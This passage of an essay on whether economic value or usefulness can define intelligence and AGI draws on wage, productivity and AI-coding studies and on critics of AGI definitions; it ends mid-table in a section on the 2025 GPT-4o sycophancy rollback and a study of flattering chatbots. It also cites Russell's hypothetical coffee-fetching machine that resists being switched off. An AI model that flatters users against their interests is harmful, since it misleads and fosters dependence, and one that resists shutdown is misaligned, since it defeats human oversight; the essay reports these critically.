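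The same thing can happen to a mental skill. Suppose the translators in a city sell 1,000 translations a year at $100 each. Then several companies start offering a program that translates just as well, and competition pushes the price down to $1. Buyers now want 10,000 translations. Total revenue falls from $100,000 to $10,000, although nobody has become worse at translating. The original 1,000 buyers save $99,000, which is more than the $90,000 in revenue that sellers lose. The other 9,000 translations go to people who would have paid between $1 and $100. If the amounts they would have paid are spread evenly over that range, these buyers gain about another $445,000.

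Revenue could also have doubled, with the same program doing the same quality of work, if buyers had wanted 200,000 translations at $1. Whether revenue rises or falls depends on how many more translations buyers want when the price drops.

Language models have already gone through a price fall of this kind. Companies charge for them by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, answers from a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The report compared models with the same score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the price fell by a factor of about 280 with no loss of ability. Harder work has become cheaper too. ARC Prize estimated that OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle when it scored 88% on the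 original ARC puzzles in December 2024. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle.

Defenders of economic value as the measure could count what buyers would pay instead of what they actually pay. This avoids the absurd result that translation ability fell by 90%, but it produces another error. In the example, the total that buyers would pay rises from at least $100,000 to at least $554,500, which would wrongly imply that translation ability rose more than fivefold. The new total mostly reflects the number of translations. It also doesn't appear in anyone's accounts, so researchers would have to estimate it, and the measure would lose much of its practical appeal.

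### Unpaid work, unwanted skill and lawsuits

If two neighbours each look after their own elderly father, no money changes hands. If they swap fathers and pay each other $20,000 a year, they generate $40,000 of recorded sales. The fathers get much the same care as before, and the carers' patience and judgement haven't changed. Volunteers who write free software or encyclopedia articles, and mathematicians whose theorems nobody buys, also use their abilities without generating sales.

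Robin Hanson argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that mathematical skill can be good evidence of general ability while having little market value of its own. People who learn mathematics well tend to learn many other hard jobs well, so a country could reasonably pick its surgeons and managers from its best mathematics students. But a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and tried to sell mathematical advice to the world would not get rich, because there is little demand for it. Hanson concludes that even very fast AI progress in mathematics and programming might change the economy slowly if it doesn't carry over to other jobs.

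Prices can also track ability without tracking any overall benefit. Suppose two companies are fighting over a patent worth $10 million, each with an ordinary lawyer who charges $100,000 and an even chance of winning. One company hires a brilliant lawyer for $1 million instead, which raises its chance to 70%. The better odds are worth $2 million to the company, more than the extra $900,000 it pays. The other company then hires an equally brilliant lawyer, and the chances return to 50%. Both lawyers earned their fees through real skill, but the two companies together are $1.8 million worse off than when they had ordinary lawyers. Unless better arguments help the court reach a fairer decision, the extra skill has only moved money from the companies to the lawyers. A researcher could use fees to rank these lawyers by ability quite well, but would go badly wrong using them to estimate how much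 good the lawyers did.

### The same worker in a richer country

*The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2008) measured how much workers' pay depends on the country they work in, using wage data on more than two million people in 43 countries. For example, it compared people born and educated in Bolivia who worked in the United States with people of the same sex, schooling and experience who were still in Bolivia.

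People who emigrate may be more able or determined than those who stay, so simply comparing the two groups' wages would exaggerate the effect of place. Clemens and his colleagues used several independent methods to correct for this. They estimated that a worker from Bolivia, the median country, would earn 2.7 times as much in the United States because of location alone. For Nigeria, the factor was 8.4.

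Even if the corrections missed a good deal, a difference that large is hard to attribute to ability, because moving to another country doesn't make a worker 8.4 times better at a job. A worker in a rich country has better machines, roads and courts, more productive colleagues, and customers with more money. Economists call these complements because they make the worker's own effort worth more.

Colleagues alone can have a large effect. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show this with a model of a tiny economy. (Legg is the Legg of Legg and Hutter, and the paper borrows their definition of intelligence.) Each of its six coders has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and the firm's product needs both. The model assumes that the weaker skill holds a firm back, so it combines the two average skills with a formula that punishes imbalance:

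Competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A firm made up of coders has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Now six writers arrive, with a skill of 9 at writing and 1 at coding. A firm with equal numbers of each has an average skill of 5 at both tasks and so a competence of 5. Output per worker rises from 5.0 to 13.8, and because firms in the model compete for workers, pay rises with it. The model then adds two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but make teams work better, and finally AI, which firms can copy as often as they like for a cost of 1 per copy:

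| Who else is in the economy | A coder's pay |
|---|---|
| Only other coders | 1.49 |
| Writers as well | 4.13 |
| Writers and coordinators | 4.15 |
| Also AI about as able as the average person | 2.90 |
| Also AI better than every human at both tasks | 0.39 |

The coder's skills are the same in every row. Her pay nearly triples because of the people she works with, then falls by about 90% because firms no longer have to compete for a scarce skill.

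A coordinator would come last in any test of people working alone, and would earn only 0.70 that way, but she earns 2.41 in a team. In the last row she earns 0.48, more than the coders and writers, because she helps the AI copies work together. Coordinating could fairly be called an ability that the tests missed, but that wouldn't explain the changes in the coder's pay, because all of the coder's abilities stay the same. Imas and colleagues stress that the scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the scenarios still illustrate how pay can fail to track ability.

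### Test scores and earnings

More intelligent people do tend to earn more. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) combined studies that had tested people's intelligence and then recorded how they were doing years later. Test scores correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.43 with job status and about 0.20 with income. Intelligence was a strong predictor of success, but not overwhelmingly better than parents' social position or school grades.

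A correlation of 0.20 means that test scores account for about 4% of the variation in income. If scores and incomes both roughly follow a bell curve, the better paid of two people picked at random will have the higher test score about 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. The correlation also varies with age, and incomes in the early twenties are especially misleading because many of the ablest people are still at university. The correlation with lifetime income may therefore be higher than 0.20, but it would have to be much higher for income to be a reliable guide to a person's intelligence.

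Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?*, studied both income and wealth, using a survey that had followed thousands of Americans since their youth. After he controlled for other factors, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. Controls of this kind can hide some of the effect of intelligence, since it may raise pay partly by helping people get through university. But the contrast between income and wealth makes sense, because wealth also depends on how much people inherit and spend.

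Job performance should track ability more closely than pay does, because pay also depends on bargaining and the state of the labour market. For decades psychologists put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at about 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. At that correlation, test scores account for about 10% of the variation in performance, down from about 26%.

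The revision depends on a statistical correction. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professionals it correlates only weakly with success, because every player is tall. Similarly, if an employer hires only people with high test scores, the scores will correlate less with performance among its staff than they would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and his colleagues argued that earlier researchers had made a large adjustment even in studies of existing employees, most of whom had not been hired on the basis of the test. Critics replied that people already in a job have usually been through some selection related to ability, so leaving out the adjustment makes the figure too low. Most of the records needed to settle this don't exist. It seems quite possible that the true value lies between the two figures, but even the higher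 one would mean that most of the variation in performance has other causes.

The relationship may also be weaker among very high earners. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the cognitive test Sweden gave to conscripts. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or 115 on an IQ scale. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

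That finding did not hold in Norway or Finland. Using records from both countries, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) found in *Steeper at the Top* that average scores kept rising among the highest earners. If the plateau were a general law, three neighbouring countries with similar economies should not differ this much, so the Swedish result is a poor basis for broad claims about the very rich. It is safer to conclude, with Strenze, that intelligence and pay are correlated across a population, but that pay is weak evidence of any one person's intelligence.

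### AI revenue, output and adoption

AI developers' revenue has grown very fast. OpenAI's sales were running at more than $20 billion a year in 2025, and in September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that the figure was near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, had put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. These reports may be off by a fair amount, but they are hard to reconcile with Hanson's remark that AI companies' revenue from customers has plateaued. He could still be right that revenue is far below what would justify the industry's spending.

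Measures of output have grown much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. For developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, the effects got smaller at each step towards a finished product:

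| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of software to users | 1.3 |

Measuring the tools' usefulness by lines of code gives a figure 13 times as high as counting releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common, at rates that varied widely between marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share had hardly any users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

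He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one such company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before, but not all of the increase was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

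The developers don't seem to have reached the target by cheating. Pull requests got larger, whereas splitting up work to inflate the count would have made them smaller. The additional pull requests also included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. But He and colleagues say their checks don't establish what the added code was worth.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Some of the increase in spending must have come from developers switching from a rival tool that the company later dropped. Even so, anyone who judged the growth in the tool's usefulness by Anthropic's sales to this company would have overestimated it many times over.

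Adoption has also risen slowly. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms saying they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. The survey counts small and large firms equally, so it understates how much of the economy uses AI. But if revenue tripled while the number of firms using AI rose by about a fifth, much of the new revenue probably came from existing customers using far more AI, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

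Hanson also argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, economists would expect the total pay of programmers to have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. The translation example is a reason to be cautious about this argument, because total pay rises with productivity only if buyers want enough extra software at the lower price. Otherwise it can stay flat or fall while every programmer gets more done.

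### Bottlenecks and slow diffusion

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects by weak links. Somebody has to review the code, decide whether to release it and support its users, and AI had sped up these steps much less than the writing. How much this matters depends on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for things that are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low enough that extra code does little to make up for the shortage.

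A simplified version with a single stage shows what that means. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into a product, with both starting at 1 and counting equally:

Output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by about 24%, compared with 26% if *A* becomes infinite. A coding model of unlimited ability would therefore add only about 2 percentage points more, and buyers would have little reason to pay more for it.

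Firms would have good reason to pay people to check AI's answers. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) summarises a working paper by Christian Catalini, who argues that as answers become nearly free, the value of human work moves to knowing what to ask and making sure the answer is right. He worries that firms will skip the checking and chase visible measures such as speed and volume. There were signs of this at the company that He et al. studied, where the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, but this is a crude measure of quality and could have missed a decline.

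The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that bottlenecks like these exist throughout the economy and will take decades to clear. Businesses have to build products around a new technology, train people to use them and reorganise the work, and governments have to adapt the law. Electricity and computers both took decades to have their full effect. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which had immediate effects and left its builders in no doubt that it had worked. Nobody would notice when an AI system crossed some threshold of ability, and no business would have to change immediately as a result.

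Narayanan and Kapoor also expect extra ability to bring little benefit in some tasks, because chance limits how well anyone can do. For example, a child can predict the roll of a fair die one time in six on average, and nobody can do better. They suspect that forecasting elections is somewhat similar, and that trained people are already close to the limit. If so, a much more intelligent forecaster would be worth hardly any more money than a trained person.

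### The coordination threshold

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) offer a different explanation in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute that accompanies their model. They think benchmarks test the wrong thing, because they test agents working alone while economic production happens in organisations. On this view, the main thing AI lacks is the ability to work together.

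In the model, raising everyone's competence lifts a firm's output without changing the size at which it is most productive per worker. Coordination does change that size. Larger firms can divide up the work more finely, but each person then has more colleagues to keep track of. If *c* is the average coordination ability of a firm's members, the best size is:

Best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

At *c* = 0.75, the value for human coders and writers, the best size is 6. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because each new member adds more than the last, and a single giant firm takes over if the market is large enough. Imas and colleagues call AI beyond this threshold "supercooperative".

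Imas and colleagues give reasons why AI might reach the threshold when people can't. Copies of one model can pass on their entire working state, so nothing is lost in explanation, and they have no careers of their own to advance. But today's agents are far from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of language models failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information or failed to check results. They also cite the Hugging Face incident as a breakdown of coordination, but it looks at least as much like a success of coordination, since the agents cooperated well and the problem was their aim.

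Slow diffusion explains the present gap better. Most US firms told the Census Bureau that they don't use AI, and how well agents work together can't explain why a firm hasn't tried one. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for unlimited use and still took ten months to double its number of pull requests, and developers gained more the longer they used the tools. AI adoption had a clear effect of about 44% in code from 2022 or later, but the effect in older code was only about 12% and could easily have been chance. We would expect this if the benefit depends on adapting everything around the tool. But ten months is much shorter than decades, so the pace inside a willing firm and the pace across an economy may be poor guides to each other.

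The model also doesn't easily account for the human review that slowed work in both studies of programmers. An AI that could reliably check its own code would remove much of that bottleneck, but it isn't clear whether this would count as competence or coordination. The coordination threshold may still matter a great deal for what happens next. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the economic effects will stay gradual even after agents learn to cooperate well, whereas the model allows for a sudden change in which firms made up of AI undercut human firms and drive them out of a market.

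### As a definition and as a rough indicator

Both explanations make it harder to define intelligence by economic value. If diffusion is slow, an unchanged model could start to outperform people at most paid work many years after its release, because businesses had finally reorganised around it. An observer could then identify AGI only in retrospect. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the human work used for comparison also changes. Once machines do a task cheaply, it loses most of its economic value and people move on to other work. The translation program would be the best translator in the city, but it would get no credit for this because it had made translation too cheap to count as valuable work.

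If coordination is what counts, the definition has to specify whether the "system" is one agent or a whole firm of them, since a thousand copies might do what no single copy could. In one case in the model, AI with only modest skill at coding and writing takes over a large market because its copies cooperate so well. An economic definition would rank that AI above a far more skilful one that works alone. Someone might accept this and say that the intelligence belongs to the firm. That view is coherent, but it means economic value can no longer be used to compare individual minds.

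Economic value can serve as a rough indicator of ability if the other influences on price stay the same. If two translation programs are sold to the same customers at the same time, and the customers still pay twice as much for one after months of using both, that one is probably the better translator. Comparisons between 2022 and 2026, or between Bolivia and the United States, don't hold those other influences constant. Sales, like test results, are better evidence of ability than of its absence, because a system that earns nothing may be useless, unknown, free or held back by a bottleneck.

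When AI can copy people's work, a fall in their pay can be evidence that the AI has become more able. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment. In the model, the arrival of AI about as able as the average person cuts a coder's pay from 4.15 to 2.90 while everyone keeps their job. A government that counted only the unemployed would miss this sign that AI had become good at coding.

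## Whose benefit counts as usefulness?

A coder whose pay falls because AI can now write code has little reason to call the AI useful, while her employer may be very pleased with it. Even if they agree about what the AI can do, they have different beneficiaries in mind, and "useful" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who is supposed to benefit.

### One sale and three accounts

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI system to sell extended warranties at $30 each. Sofas rarely break, so a warranty is worth only $15 to the average customer. Repairs and paperwork cost the shop $18 per warranty, and it also pays the system's developer $2 per sale. We can keep a separate account for each party:

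| Account | Calculation | Result of one sale |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, which owns the system | 30 − 18 − 2 | +10 |
| The customer | 15 − 30 | −15 |
| The developer | 2 | +2 |
| All three together | 10 − 15 + 2 | −3 |

The system is useful to the shop and the developer but harmful to the customer. It is also harmful on balance, because the shop spends $18 to provide something worth $15. Everything else only moves money between parties, like the extra legal fees in the patent dispute.

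The total isn't neutral either, because adding up the three rows assumes that a dollar counts equally whoever gains or loses it, and accounting can't settle whether it does. Someone who thinks customers should have read the terms might discount their losses, and the total becomes positive if a customer's dollar counts for less than 80 cents. Someone who thinks $15 matters more to a poor family than to a shop would get an even lower total.

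Suppose a new version of the system understands people better and sells twice as many warranties. The shop's gain rises from 10 to 20, and its customers' loss rises from 15 to 30. Whether intelligence causes usefulness therefore depends on whose benefit we measure. The shop's profits are decent evidence that the new version is more persuasive, but customers who ranked the two versions by how well they were served would rank the more capable one lower.

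The example counts most strongly against the claim that intelligence and usefulness are the same thing, because the system has one set of abilities but three measures of usefulness, which differ in sign. Defining intelligence as usefulness to the owner doesn't solve the problem. If the customers formed a cooperative and bought the shop, the owners' account would become 10 − 15 = −5, and by that definition the system would have lost its intelligence even though its code hadn't changed.

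### Russell's distinction

The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes intelligent machines from beneficial ones. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that we can expect them to achieve human objectives.

BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* traces the first definition to researchers who started with the idea that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and applied it directly to machines. People have their own objectives, but The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019) quotes Russell's point that machines don't, so we have to supply them, and that a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve whatever objective we supply. If we supply the wrong one, greater intelligence makes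 the result worse.

Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, illustrates this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food turned to gold too. Russell also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Even a harmless purpose can cause trouble. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

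Midas chose the objective and suffered from it himself. The warranty system is different, because the shop wanted profit and got it. Russell's distinction shows what has gone wrong when a machine's objectives differ from everyone's, but "ours" is ambiguous when people want different things. In his slides, Russell values human-level AI at about $13,500 trillion. That total could go to everyone on Earth or to a few thousand shareholders, and we can't tell from his two definitions alone which would be more beneficial.

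### Words that describe and approve

Some words both describe a thing and express approval or disapproval of it. Philosophers call the ideas behind them thick concepts. "Courageous" describes someone as acting in spite of danger and also praises them, whereas "tall" only describes and "good" does little except praise.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a thick concept, like health and well-being, because judging behaviour intelligent involves judging it desirable. If this is right, people can't define intelligence without deciding what is worth wanting, and anyone who presents a definition as purely technical has made such decisions without stating them.

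People readily call the swindler intelligent but would hesitate to call him wise, which suggests that "intelligent" expresses approval only of his skill in pursuing his ends. "Wise" seems to require that the ends be decent too. People can still disagree about which skills deserve to be called intelligent, as the example of the children in Kenya who knew herbal medicines shows.

### The choices inside definitions of AGI

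Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support their claim with a taxonomy of definitions of AGI and human-level AI. Many of their examples come from *Levels of AGI*, a framework that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023 to give the field a common language. Others come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. These are seven of the choices in the taxonomy:

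| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks count? | Work that earns money (OpenAI's Charter) | Also things people value for other reasons (*Levels of AGI*) |
| Do physical tasks count? | Yes (Wozniak) | No (*Levels of AGI*) |
| Must the system think as people do? | Yes (some cognitive scientists) | No, only results matter (*Levels of AGI*) |
| Must its abilities be general? | Yes (most who use the term "AGI") | No (Bostrom) |
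| What has the intelligence? | A single system (Chollet) | Possibly a firm or all of humanity (Bostrom) |
| Does intelligence include judging goals? | No (Legg and Hutter) | It could (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) |
| Must the definition be measurable? | Yes (*Levels of AGI*) | Not necessarily (Bostrom) |

The other two are which benchmarks to emphasise and whether to look for a general factor in machines because psychologists have found one in people.

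Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the choice on each of these points depends on what somebody thinks is worth building. When the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield writes that studying human thought will lead to more "useful" AI, they object that he doesn't specify for whom. They make the same complaint about *Levels of AGI*, which calls its shared standards useful without addressing whether they might be less useful to some people. Since the harms and benefits of AI have been unevenly distributed, they think anyone who means "useful for everyone" has to argue for that claim.

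Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also find values in definitions that their creators present as neutral. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. *Levels of AGI* rejects this test because it might create risks from badly aimed systems. The worry is sensible, since an AI could pass by swindling people. But it means that avoiding such risks was one of the purposes of the *Levels of AGI* framework, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the paper didn't state this at the start.

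*Levels of AGI* was modelled on the engineers' scale for self-driving cars, which grades cars by how much of the driving they do. Critics of that scale say it promotes a single, expert-led vision of the future of transport. It doesn't measure progress towards other goals, such as the better buses a town might prefer.

The choice about goals matters most for usefulness. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the name "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They treat it as a close relative of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Alternatively, intelligence could include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. A warranty system with that ability might tell the shop that it shouldn't be selling these warranties. They argue that whether we want machines to dissent or obey is a question about values.

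That is true of what we want to build. But we could describe the abilities of a machine that can object to its instructions, and of one that can't, without deciding which we prefer.

### Does a value choice make a measurement subjective?

Values can determine what people choose to measure without affecting the result. Doctors measure blood pressure because they care about health, but a patient's reading doesn't depend on whether her doctor wants her to live.

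In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) accept that intelligence is a thick concept and admit that the label "True Intelligence" expresses approval. They defend their definition by claiming that its five conditions on how a system should work express no approval. For example, whether a system can revise its knowledge without retraining depends on how it is organised, so people should reach the same answer whether they admire the system or dislike it.

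This reply works well for any single ability, but less well for measures that combine several. GPT-5's total on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale depends on how much weight memory is given. Nothing about GPT-5 determines that weight, so the total partly reflects a judgement about how important memory is. Universal intelligence has the same problem because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Critics are therefore right that a single overall score depends on somebody's priorities, though publishing the separate results largely fixes this.

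Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, takes the idea of a thick concept further. He holds that calling a system intelligent always means evaluating its behavior in a particular situation, never attributing to it a capacity it has in every context. He also separates an ability's value for survival from its instrumental and moral value. Intelligence has clearly helped people to farm, cure diseases and settle in deserts, but he doubts that it has helped the species to last. Horseshoe crabs, which have never invented anything that could wipe them out, have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

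The comparison is unfair to humans because it compares one species with a group of related ones and leaves out the many unintelligent species that died out. But Klotz identifies a real difference between beneficiaries. An invention could make every person alive today richer and still shorten humanity's future, so even "useful to people" can mean useful to those alive now or useful to humanity over the long term.

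### The political history of "intelligence"

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) finds that people have often used the concept of intelligence to justify ruling over others. Plato thought the ideal ruler would be a philosopher with a good memory who learned quickly. Aristotle went further and argued that people who lack reason are slaves by nature, and that this made it right for men to rule women and masters to rule slaves. For most of the next two thousand years, Cave argues, Europeans put more weight on piety and inherited rank. Aristotle's argument became attractive again when colonial powers needed to justify taking other people's land.

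Intelligence tests provided numbers to support the argument. In the United States, psychologists in the eugenics movement, which aimed to stop people it considered inferior from having children, turned Binet's test into a way of ranking everyone. One of them, Lewis Terman, revised the test in 1916 and predicted that research would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Another, Carl Brigham, used the army's tests of 1.75 million recruits to rank what he called races. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

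The tests had also come to benefit different people. Binet's test was supposed to help the child who took it. Brigham's analysis served people who wanted to restrict immigration, and harmed the families that the new laws excluded. A test can be equally accurate in both uses, so we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it helps the people who take it.

Cave thinks this history still influences how people talk about AI. For instance, he questions a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and others that claimed everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. People in the eighteenth century would have given more credit to hard work and thrift. He also cites research showing that academic fields which prize "brilliance" have fewer women and African Americans. He suggests that affluent white men may worry most about superintelligent machines because their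 position has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence.

That last suggestion may explain some people's fears, but it doesn't show whether the fears are justified. Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence and doesn't want to abandon the word. His history most strongly challenges the assumption that more intelligent people deserve more power. Someone who calls a machine or a person more intelligent has at most described an ability, and needs a separate argument to show that anyone should obey that machine or person.

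### Who gains from a vague definition

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a similar argument about AI companies. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI "a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow lead to endless abundence". They think definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he doesn't have a short definition. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever used to lead colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI!"

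They argue that the vagueness helps companies raise money and avoid responsibility. If AGI will cure all diseases and solve climate change, spending on anything else looks wasteful and regulation looks like an obstacle. They connect these promises to Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure that Donald Trump announced with company leaders in January 2025. They connect the same promises to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed that year and the Senate later dropped.

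Some of their case is now out of date. They described chatbots as programs that are good only at predicting words, which is hard to reconcile with what models have since done in unfamiliar games and in mathematics. But their argument about interests doesn't depend on AI being weak. If anything, it matters more when a company could build something powerful, because more money and influence then depend on what counts as success.

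A precise definition can also serve someone's interests. The profit threshold in Microsoft's contract was quite precise, but it reflected what OpenAI's investors were owed. If a company has an interest in a definition, that is a good reason to want outsiders to apply it.

### Two ways to name the beneficiary

In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), Robert Sternberg defines adaptive intelligence as using one's abilities for the common good as well as one's own. He argues that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet people have gone on damaging the climate and handling epidemics badly. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to one's environment, he thinks, a species that is ruining its environment can't be as intelligent as the scores suggest.

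The swindler has very little adaptive intelligence. If he started using his talents to expose other swindlers, his adaptive intelligence would rise sharply, even though he would read people and plan ahead exactly as well as before. It seems clearer to say that his aims would have improved. Climate change is also weak evidence that people lack ability, because each country may understand the problem perfectly well and still prefer that others pay to solve it.

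The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson propose a different goal for AI without redefining intelligence. According to MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?*, they want developers to switch from pursuing "machine intelligence" (machines that match or outdo human thinking) to pursuing "machine usefulness" (machines that mainly enhance what people can do). They fear that pursuing machine intelligence while maximising shareholder returns will shift power from workers to managers and increase inequality. They also recommend giving people ownership of the data used to build AI and taxing large companies at higher rates.

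Their proposal makes sense only if intelligence and usefulness are different, since otherwise developers who pursued one would automatically get the other. If they are different, a less intelligent machine might be the better one to build. For example, a simple program that shows a nurse which patients are getting worse might help her more than a more intelligent one that replaces her.

But enhancing people's abilities doesn't guarantee a benefit to everyone. If the warranty system instead prompted a human salesman, it would enhance his abilities, and customers would lose just as much. Replacing people can also bring large benefits. When a program took over the translators' work in the earlier example, buyers gained several times what sellers lost. Acemoglu and Johnson have good reasons to care about workers, who rarely get to choose the technology, but a city would still need to compare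 the translators' losses with the gains of everyone who can now read a foreign letter.

### Pleasing users without serving them

The people who use a system may not be reliable judges of whether it is useful to them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that its users seemed to like.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April. Within days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

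OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses and making highly rated ones more likely. The update added ratings from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

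Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted. In its published rules, OpenAI had told its models not to be sycophantic. In Russell's terms, the training had rewarded an objective that was close to users' real objectives but not the same, and the difference became visible when the model got better at pursuing the rewarded objective.

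### The experiments on flattering advice

The GPT-4o episode showed that flattery can please people, but not how much it affects them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured this effect. The researchers first gave 11 language models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

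Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 cases in which the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models still took the poster's side in 51% of them. The Decoder describes an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

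Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after approving replies than after disapproving ones:

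| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
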